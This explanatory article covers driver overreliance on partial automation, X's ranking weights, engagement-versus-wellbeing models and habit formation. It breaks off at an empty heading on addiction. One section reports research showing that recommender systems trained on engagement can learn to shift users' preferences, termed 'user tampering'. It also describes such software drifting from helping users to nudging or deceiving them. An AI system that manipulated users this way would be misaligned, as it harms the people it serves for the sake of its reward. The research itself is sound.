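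The name probably matters less once people have used a system for a while. IIHS later asked owners whether they were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving. The share who said they were ranged from 12% to about half, and was highest for General Motors' Super Cruise, not Autopilot. Super Cruise allows hands-free driving, which may persuade owners more than marketing does. Volvo drivers also became distracted while using a system with a modest name, Pilot Assist.

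### Are the drivers to blame?

McGee was certainly at fault. Tesla says he was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control. Some drivers also neglect their duty to watch the road far more than others. Ten of the 14 drivers in the Autopilot study never had a lockout.

But blaming individuals doesn't explain why the same lapses occur with different manufacturers' systems, among people who had received training and were driving cars fitted with cameras. A carmaker can be nearly certain that some customers will look away at the wrong moment, even if it can't predict which ones. The driver can therefore be at fault for the lapse, and the company for a design that is safe only if nobody lapses. The Miami jury reached roughly that conclusion, assigning two-thirds of the responsibility to McGee. Assigning all of it to the driver would come close to the "moral crumple zone",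 although a driver who could have looked up had more control than that term implies.

Carmakers could defend a system that tempts some people into carelessness if it prevented more crashes than it caused. The evidence that partial automation does this is weak so far. The NTSB cites an IIHS comparison of older Nissan and BMW models, which found that adding partial automation to cars with crash-avoidance features did not lower their crash rates. Bystanders, like the people standing beside the road in Key Largo, are also exposed to the risk without getting the convenience.

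### Can driver monitoring fix it?

Cameras are better than steering sensors because they can at least show where the driver is looking. In a fatal Autopilot crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, the system had detected force on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes it was on.

The rules for interpreting that information matter a great deal. Euro NCAP, a European car-safety rating programme, gives its top ratings only to cars that warn drivers who look away for about three seconds at a time, or for a total of ten seconds in any thirty. A driver must look at the road for two full seconds to reset the count. The man in San Antonio had looked away for between 14 and 20 of his last 30 seconds, so a system built to these rules should have warned him about his repeated glances away.

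It might not have saved the Honda's driver. Ford's system had already warned the Ford's driver twice in those 30 seconds, the second time 8 seconds before the crash, and he went back to looking at the screen. Stronger consequences may work better than more reminders. In the Autopilot study, lockouts became rarer over the month, although one person accounted for most of them. Mueller and colleagues suggest that systems should escalate sooner for drivers who repeatedly stop paying attention.

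Drivers can also fail to intervene while watching the road. For *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues tested 76 drivers on a track, in a car that steered and controlled its speed very reliably until it met an obstacle it would not avoid. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of them (28%) still hit the obstacle while looking at it. Many had expected the car to avoid it, a mistake that a gaze-tracking camera could not have detected.

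For this reason, the NTSB prefers designs that give the driver something to do. Some systems share the steering, so the car wanders slightly within its lane and the driver has to help. This keeps drivers more engaged but makes the ride less smooth, so manufacturers would have to sell a safer product that feels worse. The approach also can't work in a hands-free system.

### Reliance without craving

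The people in these cases did not need to crave automation to stop supervising it. Overreliance rests on a mistaken belief, so good evidence can correct it. If the man in San Antonio had known that his cruise control would not slow down for a parked car at 75 mph, he would have had a strong reason to look up. Someone with a craving, however, may know exactly what the thing they crave does to them and still want it. A driver who goes back to an ordinary car may find long trips more tiring, but is unlikely to crave the automation.

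Three of the four drivers whom Autopilot locked out tried to switch it back on, two of them within two seconds. Mueller and colleagues think these drivers may have missed or misunderstood the lockout message, so their attempts may not show a craving for the automation. The researchers also list addictive smartphone behaviour and boredom among the reasons people multitask at the wheel. A driver can be indifferent to the automation and still use the attention it frees to check a phone.

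## How does a recommender system decide what to show, and whose goal does it serve?

People who open a feed rarely tell it what they want, so most large feeds use predicted responses in place of instructions.

X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest large feed to examine because the company publishes much of its ranking code. Researchers thought its January 2026 release revealed too little to show how the feed works, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). On 13 August the company added the numerical weights it uses to rank posts, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*.

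### From a few thousand posts to 35

When a user opens X's "For You" feed, the system first gathers candidate posts. X (2026) describes two main sources: accounts the user follows, and other accounts whose posts a machine-learning system selects as promising for that user. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the code by the blogger JOPR, puts the pool at a few thousand posts.

A ranking model then makes about 60 predictions for each post. It estimates how likely this user is to like the post, reply to it, copy its link, mute its author or report it, and how many seconds the user will spend looking at it. A formula combines the predictions into one score. The system selects 50 posts, checks them against its visibility rules and shows 35, which leaves 15 spares to replace any that fail the check.

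The system then records what the user does, and this recent activity affects which candidates it retrieves next time. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* explains that the ranking model is also trained on past likes, replies and reposts to learn which kinds of post attract a response. Each feed therefore helps shape later ones, and this loop also matters for habits.

The model learns its probabilities from data, but people at X choose how much each response counts. Publishing these weights reveals those choices but not what the model has learned, so any political bias it picked up in training would not be visible in the code.

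### Scoring three posts

Leaving out some later adjustments, a post's score is a weighted sum:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

In August, X's algorithm gave a like a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and tapping "not interested" −43.2, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who reads each release of the code.

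Suppose a user follows a musician, a political commentator and a cyclist, none of whom follows back, and each has just posted. The probabilities below are invented, and the scores use only these four responses.

| Post | Like | Reply | Copy link | "Not interested" | Score, August | Score, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musician's holiday photo | 30% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Commentator's insult to a rival party | 4% | 12% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
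| Cyclist's guide to fixing brakes | 15% | 1% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.48 | 0.50 |

For the insult, the August calculation is:

(0.5 × 0.04) + (5 × 0.12) + (20 × 0.005) − (43.2 × 0.005) = 0.504

The system ranks the photo last, although the user is more likely to like it than any other post. It ranks the insult first because the user may well reply, and it gives a furious reply the same weight as a grateful one.

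X changes the weights often. Mick reports that by early December the weight for a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight for "not interested" had fallen to −55.72. If the other two weights stayed at 5 and 20, as they seem to have done, the brake guide now ranks above the insult. That change would come from X's new weights, since the user's tastes are the same as in August.

The formula multiplies each weight by the predicted probability that the user will respond that way, so rare responses need large weights to make any difference. Reporting a post had a weight of −234. If the user has a one in 10,000 chance of reporting a post, that prediction lowers its score by only 0.023. Some people wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, because its weight is 468 times that of a like, but the formula doesn't count reports that other people have already made.

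### Adjustments for authors, advertisers and the law

After adding up a post's score, the system multiplies it by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow the account. If the insult had come from a stranger, its August score would have been 0.38 and the brake guide would have come first. The system also reduces an author's second post to 62.5% of its score and the third to 43.75%, which stops one busy account from filling the feed.

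Those two adjustments plausibly help the reader, but others mainly serve someone else. The system can lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around 15th or 16th place, which gives newcomers a chance to find an audience. It can also move posts after ranking them so that advertisements appear only beside content that suits the advertiser. A filter also removes some posts from recommendations to comply with Brazilian electoral law.

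The order of a feed is a compromise between several parties, and the user has little say in that compromise. Newspapers also arrange their pages around advertisements, though few readers feel betrayed by it.

### How a well-meaning platform can go wrong

A company that ignored advertisers and wanted only to make its users happy could still make them worse off. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show how in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* by comparing a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. If a guest empties the bowl, the host can't tell from that alone whether the guest loved the chips or hopes the host will put the bowl somewhere else.

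Their model splits the user into two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the item the user has just seen. With probability *p*, the item appeals to it, and the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. The reflective self came to the app for a reason and stays interested after each item with probability *q*. While it is interested, an item is worth *v* to it on average. The user could have spent the same time on something else worth *W*.

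A session then has two parts. The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. After that the items are worth nothing to it, but the user keeps going until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. This takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each one costs the user *W* in lost time. Adding the two parts gives:

expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

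expected net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *Wp*/(1 − *p*)

Kleinberg and his co-authors call *p* "moreishness". If *v* is 1.5, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.9, the reflective part of the session lasts 10 items and is worth 5.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 19 | −4 |

When *p* is 0.9, the user would rather not open the app. The model assumes that people foresee this and stay away, so the 19-item session never happens and engagement drops to zero. Engagement is therefore highest when *p* is 5/6, the point at which the user gains nothing from the visit. If a company kept making its content harder to stop consuming, sessions would grow longer until the user suddenly quit.

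A company can't tell from session length alone whether visits have become more or less valuable to users. Suppose sessions grow from 11 items to 14. Moreishness may have risen from 0.5 to 0.8, reducing the value of a visit from 4 to 1. Or the content may have improved, so that the reflective self stays interested for 13 items instead of 10, raising the value to 5.5.

Offering a choice of items may not solve the problem. In an extension of the model, the user scans a row of thumbnails and immediately clicks any that appeals to the impulsive self. If each thumbnail has a 20% chance of appealing to it, the chance that at least one does is 67% in a row of five and 89% in a row of ten. More options also give the reflective self something better to pick. The best number therefore depends on the content, but a company that maximises engagement will tend to show too many.

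Engagement is sometimes a good guide to what benefits users. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising it is close to ideal for users if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. In their model, content can also be both more moreish and more worthwhile, so users may have a better visit even when the content is somewhat more moreish. Engagement and user benefit can also diverge without any temptation, as when people sit through a long series of instructional videos but needed only one short one.

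The model is theoretical, and two of its assumptions are questionable. The first is that people can accurately judge what a visit will be worth. Someone who underestimates their impulsiveness would open the app even when *p* is 0.9, and lose 4 each time. The second is that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones. That seems right for a person who regrets last night's scrolling, but less so for one who always plans to read about economics and always happily watches football instead.

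Still, the argument matters because it means a feed can fail the shared goal condition without any conflict of interest.

### Comparing the feed with what users say they want

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether real feeds have this problem by asking Twitter users about the posts in their own feeds.

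Over two weeks in February 2023, researchers recruited 806 US Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all of these in random order, saying how the author seemed to feel, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also said whether the author was hostile to the other side.

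The comparison feed contained only accounts that people had chosen to follow, which helped separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of those choices. The results below are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much ratings vary from tweet to tweet.

| Outcome | Engagement feed compared with newest-first feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 SD |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 SD |
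| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 SD |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 SD |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 SD |

If ratings followed a bell curve, a rise of 0.47 SD would make the average tweet in the engagement feed angrier than about 68% of those in the newest-first feed. By the same calculation, users would prefer it to only about 52% of them. When the tweets were political, users preferred those in the newest-first feed.

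This is good evidence that the ranking increases anger beyond what people's choice of accounts would produce. It is weaker evidence about lasting effects, because participants rated single tweets at one point in time. They were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and rating 20 tweets carefully is unlike scrolling past them.

### The drawback of ranking by stated preference

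One remedy is to rank posts by what users say they want. Milli and her colleagues simulated this by keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, out of the roughly 20 that person had rated. The resulting feed contained less anger, more happiness and fewer partisan tweets than the engagement feed.

But the feed based on what users said they wanted became less partisan almost entirely by dropping tweets from the other side. It also contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards their opponents. Giving users what they say they want could therefore leave them hearing less from people who disagree with them.

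The small pool may have exaggerated this. Engagement ranking had already selected about half of the 20 tweets, so there may have been few polite tweets from opponents to choose from. Milli and colleagues also tried a variant that broke ties between equally wanted tweets by favouring those without hostility to political opponents, and it contained much less hostility without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side.

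### Has the feed changed since 2023?

Recent audits of X, formerly Twitter, find a similar pattern under its new ranking model. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) compared X's For You feed with its chronological Following feed and found that the For You feed amplified toxic content by 39% and polarising content by 32%. It amplified toxic content by 80% for left-leaning users but had no significant effect for right-leaning users.

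For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues collected the feeds of 715 US users and surveyed their values. They found that the For You feed tended to favour posts that conflicted with those values. This is probably because people reply to posts they object to, as Petrova explains in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (2026), and the ranking model learns from those replies. The effect was greater for Democrats, for unclear reasons, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026).

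X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, said the company had since changed the algorithm and cut its recommendations of such "ragebait" roughly tenfold. X had not officially responded when the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported this in *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容，以提高用户互动率* (2026). The data therefore describe an earlier version of the feed, and only a new audit could show how much it has improved.

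*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes an experiment in which a browser extension reordered people's X feeds. Those who saw fewer hostile political posts spent slightly less time on the site and gave fewer likes, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. A company that judged the change by engagement alone would have rejected it.

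### Could a feed gain by changing its users' tastes?

We have assumed so far that the user's preferences stay fixed while the system tries to predict their responses. But a recommender could also get more engagement by changing what people like.

This possibility arises most clearly with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward over time. Suppose a viewer watches 40% of the documentaries an app recommends and 20% of the celebrity clips, but develops a taste for the clips after the app has recommended 20 of them, and then watches 70%. Over 100 recommendations, documentaries would produce 40 views. Celebrity clips would produce 60, with 4 from the first 20 recommendations and 56 from the other 80.

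A system that optimises only the next recommendation would always choose a documentary, but one that maximises the total would do better by encouraging the new taste, even if nobody at the company intended this and the viewer would have objected at the start.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), Evans and Kasirzadeh simulated a simple media app and trained it with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action. The app learned to make recommendations that shifted its simulated users' preferences, a behavior the paper calls "user tampering".

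In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll and colleagues measured the harm that shifting users' preferences could do by comparing a simulated recommender trained only on engagement with one also penalized for causing such shifts.

| Whose preferences judge the recommendations | Engagement only | With a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Users as the recommender left them | 7.49 | 5.28 |
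| Users as they were at the start | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Users as they would be after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The engagement-only recommender was the better of the two when judged by the preferences users had after it changed them, but worthless when judged by the preferences they had when they first opened the app. The last row is included because tastes change anyway, so a person's starting preferences aren't a perfect standard either.

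Simulated users change however the programmers specify. These experiments therefore show that a recommender can have an incentive to change its users if their tastes are malleable enough, but they don't show how malleable real people's tastes are.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved users' political opinions in a conservative direction. According to Nature Asia (2026), the experiment involved nearly 5,000 users, and the effects persisted after people returned to the chronological feed. The researchers ran it without X's cooperation, which removes a common worry about platform research. Earlier experiments that switched off the algorithm on Facebook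 and Instagram had found no political effects.

So a feed can change what people think, at least on one platform in one period. But this isn't evidence of user tampering, because the algorithm may have changed opinions simply by showing more conservative posts. To establish tampering, researchers would have to show that the change in opinion itself increased later engagement, and that training had favoured the change for that reason.

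The formula X has published adds up predicted responses to individual posts, so it doesn't plan weeks ahead. But companies often choose between versions of a ranking system by testing which one keeps more users. A version that made people more partisan, and so more eager to come back, could win such a test without anyone knowing why. This is speculation, but it would be hard to rule out from outside a company.

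### The platforms' case that engagement tracks value

Companies that rank by engagement can reply that behaviour is better evidence of what people want than survey answers are. A person may say in a survey that they want more foreign news and then skip every article about it. Behaviour also covers every user and every post, whereas surveys produce orders of magnitude less data, so a company that ignored engagement would know very little about most of its users.

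Some evidence supports them. In Twitter's own randomised tests, people spent more time on the site with the engagement-based feed than with the chronological one. Participants in the 2023 experiment slightly preferred the engagement-based feed's tweets overall, and reading them made people happier as well as angrier. The feed failed most clearly on political tweets, which are only part of what people read on Twitter.

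This is modest support, though. We can't use time spent to judge whether time spent is a good measure. The comparison was also easy, since a chronological feed doesn't try to choose the best posts. We might have expected a system that makes dozens of predictions about each person to beat it by more than 0.06 SD.

The companies can also argue that they don't reward engagement indiscriminately. The Twitter code released in 2023 gave a large negative weight to predicted complaints such as "not interested". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* supports this because users can improve their feeds by teaching the algorithm what they don't want, though it favours more explicit controls. X's current code also has a place for a survey in the feed. Its December release includes labels for posts that fish for replies, and according to X's description,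 predicted replies to those posts don't count towards their ranking. Mick couldn't confirm that this exclusion was switched on.

Platforms that adopt measures like these narrow the gap between engagement and value, but they also acknowledge that it exists. Before tapping "not interested", a user has to notice the problem, find the button and believe that it works, so someone who watches twenty clips and regrets it an hour later may never tell the app.

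The companies' best argument is probably that unhappy users leave, so a business that depends on people coming back can't make their visits worthless for long. Kleinberg and colleagues allow for this in their model, and they suggest that companies track how many people open the app as well as how long each session lasts. Longer sessions among fewer users would be a sign of trouble. But in their model people leave only when a visit has lost all its value, so a company could keep them with a feed far worse than the one they would choose. The risk of losing users is even smaller if people open the app out of habit, without considering whether the visit will be worth it.

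## How does repeated use turn into a habit that is hard to stop?

Several processes can bring people back to an app or keep them there once they have opened it, and the effect of changing the app depends on which one is at work. Making a feed duller should reduce a person's use if they open it because they expect to enjoy it, but may make little difference if they open it because their phone is on the table.

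### Acting on a cue

A habit can persist even when the act has stopped being rewarding. Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011) showed this in *The Pull of the Past* with fresh and stale popcorn at a cinema. People who habitually ate popcorn at the cinema ate as much of the stale as of the fresh, and their hunger and how much they liked the popcorn made little difference. According to Lumen Learning's *Healthy Habits*, freshness mattered much more in a meeting room, even to people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema.

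The researchers also disrupted the habit inside the cinema by having people eat with their non-dominant hand. Even those with strong habits then ate much less stale popcorn than fresh, the University of Southern California reported. The awkward movement seems to have made them notice what they were eating.

A habit usually starts with a goal, but a person can later act on it without one. A commuter may first open a news app at the bus stop to follow an election, and still open it there a year later when she has no interest in the news. On social media, the cues that trigger habits include notifications, the layout of the app and the feed itself, according to Anderson and Wood (2023).

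### How long does a habit take to form?

A popular answer is 21 days, which comes from Maxwell Maltz's self-help book *Psycho-Cybernetics*. Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2010), in *How are habits formed*, tried to measure it. They asked 96 volunteers, mostly postgraduate students, to choose a healthy act and do it every day for 12 weeks after the same daily event, such as eating a piece of fruit with lunch. The volunteers regularly rated how automatic the act felt, on a scale from 0 to 42. The researchers then fitted a curve to each person's ratings:

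rating on day *x* = plateau − gap × e^(−*cx*)

The gap is the difference between the starting rating and the plateau, and *c* sets how quickly it closes. Suppose someone starts at 3, with a plateau of 30 and a *c* of 0.044. Her rating rises by nearly 10 points in the first ten days, but by less than 1 point in the ten days before day 66, when it reaches 95% of the plateau.

In the experiment, habits took a median of 66 days to level off, with a range from 18 to 254 days, and missing a single day did little harm. But the curve fitted well for only 39 people, and the experiment lasted 84 days, so any longer time is an extrapolation. In *The Shape of Habits*, de Wit, Bieleke and colleagues planned to repeat the experiment with 800 people because nobody had yet replicated such an influential result. In *HabitWalk*, a trial of walking habits, only two of 24 people followed a curve that levelled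 off.

*Time to Form a Habit* (Singh, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 20 experiments on health habits, four of which reported how long the habits took to form. Times for individual participants ranged from 4 to 335 days. In one of the four, only 23% of participants reached the researchers' threshold for a habit.

These figures are a poor guide to phones. The volunteers were trying to form a habit, usually by doing something once a day. Someone who opens an app 30 times a day gets as many repetitions in three days as someone who eats fruit at lunch gets in 90, but the habit doesn't necessarily form 30 times as fast. The cues may vary, and repetitions close together may count for less. Researchers know even less about how habits fade, as *The temporal trajectories of habit decay in daily life* points out.

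### Learning from rewards

People usually start repeating an act because they get something out of it. A standard model of this assumes that they keep an estimate, *V*, of how rewarding the next visit will be, and correct it after each one:

*V* becomes *V* + *a*(*r* − *V*)

Here *r* is the reward from the latest visit, and *r* − *V* is the prediction error, or how much better the visit was than expected. The learning rate, *a*, sets how much one visit changes the estimate. Suppose *V* starts at 0, *a* is 0.1 and every visit brings a reward of 1. The first visit raises *V* to 0 + 0.1 × (1 − 0) = 0.1, and the second raises it to 0.1 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.19.

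| Visit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *V* afterwards | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

Each visit raises *V* by less than the one before, because the reward is less of a surprise. If the app then became worthless, *V* would fall by a tenth with each visit, to 0.23 after ten more. Someone who learned only from rewards would lose interest in a bad feed, but a habitual user might keep opening it, as the cinema-goers kept eating stale popcorn.

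Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, tested whether people's posting follows this kind of learning. In their model, which is more elaborate than the one above, people estimate the average rate at which they receive likes, then decide how long to wait before posting again. Posting takes effort, but people miss out on more likes by waiting when their posts are getting a lot of them, so they should post sooner at those times.

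The researchers fitted the model to more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. On Instagram, the gap between posts was about 18%, or roughly eight hours, shorter when a person's estimated rate of likes was high rather than low. On the forums, it was 8% to 18% shorter. For about 70% of the Instagram users, the model explained the timing of posts better than a model without learning.

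A correlation like this could have another cause. Someone on an exciting holiday may post more often and also get more likes because their photos are better. The researchers therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people posted memes for 25 minutes and received likes that seemed to come from other participants. The gaps between posts were about 11% longer when each post received 0 to 9 likes than when it received 10 to 19. This is good evidence that likes affect how soon people post again, though it comes from a single short session.

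It is much weaker evidence about scrolling. Someone who only watches videos receives no likes, so the reward would have to be something harder to count, such as a funny clip.

### When habit takes over from reward

Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026), in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, combined both processes in one model and fitted it to the posts of 2,696 Twitter users. The reward part shortens the gap before the next post when the last one got more likes than expected. The habit part repeats the person's recent average gap, regardless of likes. The combined model described people's posting better than either part alone, and better than the model of Lindström and colleagues.

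People who posted more often relied more on the habit part. This fits earlier research, cited by Turner and colleagues, in which frequent posters responded less to changes in rewards. But the link is weak, since posting frequency accounts for only about 1% of the variation in how much people relied on habit. The model may also classify planned routines as habit. For example, a columnist who promotes her new article every Friday plans every post, but she posts at steady intervals regardless of likes.

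Turner and colleagues found no significant relationship between reliance on habit and wellbeing. They suggest that for habitual users, changing the interface may work better than changing the rewards.

### What dopamine does and doesn't explain

Since the 1990s, neuroscientists have linked short bursts of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, more closely to the prediction error than to pleasure itself. In the table above, the reward is 1 every time, but the prediction error falls from 1 on the first visit to 0.39 on the tenth. If dopamine follows the error, a reliable reward should produce smaller and smaller bursts. This differs from the popular account, in which each like or notification delivers a "hit" of dopamine and users get hooked on the pleasure.

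Lindström and colleagues cite brain-imaging experiments in which likes and other social rewards engaged much the same brain mechanisms as food or money. This overlap doesn't make likes resemble a drug, because meals and jokes are rewarding too. Most such experiments also measure blood flow rather than dopamine.

Lindström and colleagues discuss a theory that the brain's background level of dopamine tracks the average rate of reward, but they say their data cannot show what happens in the brain. Dopamine probably helps people learn to return to a feed, but it probably also helps them learn to return to a good café, so its role is weak evidence about whether they can stop using the feed.

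### Are feeds like slot machines?

Critics often compare refreshing a feed to pulling the lever of a slot machine, because the next reward is unpredictable in both. The comparison goes back to laboratory work with animals, much of it by the psychologists Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner in the 1950s. If a pigeon gets grain after every fiftieth peck, it tends to pause after each reward. If the grain arrives after fifty pecks on average, but any peck might produce it, the pigeon pecks quickly and hardly pauses. Animals rewarded only some of the time also tend to keep responding longer after the rewards stop than animals rewarded every time.

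One explanation is that unpredictable rewards make it hard to notice when an app has got worse. Suppose each visit has a one in ten chance of showing the user something enjoyable. Even if the app has not changed, twenty visits in a row will all be dull about 12% of the time, so such a run is only weak evidence that it has got worse. If every earlier visit had been enjoyable, the user would notice a single dull one.

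The simple learning rule does not by itself make unpredictable rewards more attractive than steady ones with the same average. If half of all visits bring a reward of 1 and the rest bring nothing, *V* eventually fluctuates around 0.5, the same value it would settle at if every visit brought exactly 0.5. Any extra attraction would have to come from something the rule leaves out.

There is little direct evidence that feeds have this attraction. In the meme experiment, the number of likes was unpredictable in both conditions, and the researchers changed only the average. Turner and colleagues mention that intermittent rewards might make people rely more on habit, but they didn't test this. A proper test would give people feeds of equal average quality, some steady and some erratic, and see who came back more often.

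The analogy is also open to doubt. A slot machine pays out at random, whereas a recommender system is designed to put the most appealing items first, which should make a good result more predictable. Many harmless activities, such as fishing or browsing in a second-hand bookshop, also offer unpredictable rewards. Unpredictability may make feeds harder to leave, but it can't be enough on its own to make a habit hard to stop.

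### When nothing marks the end

When people reach the last page of a newspaper or the closing credits of a television programme, they have to do something to continue, so they are likely to ask themselves whether they want to. Infinite scroll and autoplay remove the need to act. This can prolong a visit even for someone using the app for the first time, who has no habit or history of rewards.

Suppose a woman has to press a button to start each new episode of a series. Each time, she considers stopping, and one time in four she does, so she watches four episodes on average. With autoplay, she considers stopping only half the time, so she stops after one episode in eight and watches eight on average, although she likes the series no more than before. The figures are invented, but the reasoning matches the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which the impulsive self continues without considering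 whether to leave.

Even a short pause might help people avoid acting on habit. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* describes experiments in which people had to switch between two sets of responses after practising one set more than the other. The people with the most practice were more likely to fall back on the familiar responses when they answered within about a second. When they took 2.5 to 3 seconds, this tendency largely disappeared. A ten-second countdown between episodes gives viewers much more time than that, whereas a short-video feed can start the next clip almost at once.

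Choosing a response in a laboratory is very different from choosing whether to go to bed, so experiments that switch autoplay off are a better test of how much autoplay matters. Stopping points can also be inconvenient, since someone listening to music while cooking would not want to confirm every song.

### Notifications as manufactured cues

Anderson and Wood explain in *No, you are not addicted to your digital device*, republished by Medical Xpress (2021), that repeated use forms associations in memory between a site and cues such as its alerts. A company can't create every cue, such as a bus stop in someone's day, but it can send alerts to their phone.

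A notification can get people to check their phones without any habit if it contains something they want to know, but a habit could make them check even when it doesn't. The same buzz may signal a message from a friend or a post by a stranger, and people often pick up the phone before they know which. Useful alerts could therefore train people to respond to useless ones too.

This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. In *HabitWalk*, repeating the walk after its usual cue strengthened the habit, while the researchers' prompts had no detectable effect on it. The trial was small, and a reminder to exercise is less enticing than a notification that someone has commented on a photo.

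Turning off notifications doesn't remove everyday cues to check the phone, such as getting into bed or waiting for a lift. Anderson and Wood describe students who used social media less after they moved their phone charger further away or carried the phone in a purse instead of a pocket. These changes make the phone less noticeable and a little harder to reach, so they may help with everyday cues as well as notifications.

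### Four ways to get a response

Most large feeds learn, as their users do. Christopher Burr, Nello Cristianini and James Ladyman (2018) analysed what happens when software receives a reward that depends on what a person does, such as a recommender system that gets a point for every click. As with X's feed, each of the person's responses also affects what the software shows next.

Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman distinguish four ways in which such software can get the response that earns the reward.

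| Method | How it works | Example in a video app |
|---|---|---|
| Trading | Offers something expected to benefit the user as well | Suggests a repair video to someone with a leaking tap |
| Nudging | Relies on predictable biases, without lying or changing what the user stands to gain | Plays the next clip by default |
| Deception | Misrepresents what the user will get | Shows a thumbnail of a scene that isn't in the clip |
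| Coercion | Removes options or attaches conditions to them | Makes the viewer sit through a promotion first |

Whether the user benefits depends on more than the method. A fitness tracker that reminds its owner to go for a walk is nudging them, possibly towards something they want on reflection.

Software that learns from clicks can also shift from trading with users to nudging or deceiving them, without anyone intending it, if well-timed cliffhangers or misleading thumbnails get more clicks than useful videos.

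Burr and his co-authors call lasting changes in the user second-order effects. These can arise because people, like the system, learn by trial and error, so the user and the system train each other. Suppose that one night in bed, a man watches a video of someone restoring an old clock. The system shows him more such videos the next night, and he learns that opening the app in bed is soothing. After a few weeks he opens it there without thinking. The system records his visits and gets better at choosing what keeps him watching at that hour.

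Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman suggest that this process could change people's beliefs or even produce behavioural addiction. They make a conceptual argument and don't show how often either happens.

### When use leads to more use

A woman who needs a hotel in Lisbon opens a booking site, reserves a room and leaves. She no longer needs a room, so she has no reason to continue. Engineers call this negative feedback. A video feed can produce positive feedback, in which watching one clip makes her more likely to watch another, and visiting today makes her more likely to return tomorrow.

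Daily use can level off even with positive feedback. Suppose a user has a good reason to spend ten minutes a day on an app, and each minute she spends there today adds *k* minutes tomorrow. Her daily use will settle at 10/(1 − *k*) minutes if *k* is less than 1.

| Extra minutes tomorrow per minute today (*k*) | Daily use once it settles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 minutes |
| 0.5 | 20 minutes |
| 0.8 | 50 minutes |
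| 0.9 | 100 minutes |

If *k* reached 1, her use would keep growing until sleep, work or something else got in the way. This is an illustration rather than a measurement, but it suggests how the same design could leave one person at 20 minutes a day and another at 100. A small change in design may also matter most to people who already use the app heavily, since raising *k* from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles their time.

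The contrast between the two services isn't absolute. Booking companies also use offers and loyalty points to bring customers back, and someone who has caught up with her friends' news may happily close a feed. But the booking company earns its commission when she completes her booking. Ranking a feed by engagement gives no weight to her satisfaction if she leaves early, and it counts visits made out of habit the same as those she chose to make.

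## Is heavy use of feeds an addiction?

Screen time alone can't show whether someone is addicted to an app. A woman who used to spend ten minutes a day on an app and now spends 100 may be addicted, or she may have found a hobby or made friends abroad. Psychiatrists would ask whether she has lost control and come to serious harm, while economists would ask whether she uses the app more than she would choose to in advance. Far more people have a problem by the economists' standard.

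### What the diagnostic manuals recognise

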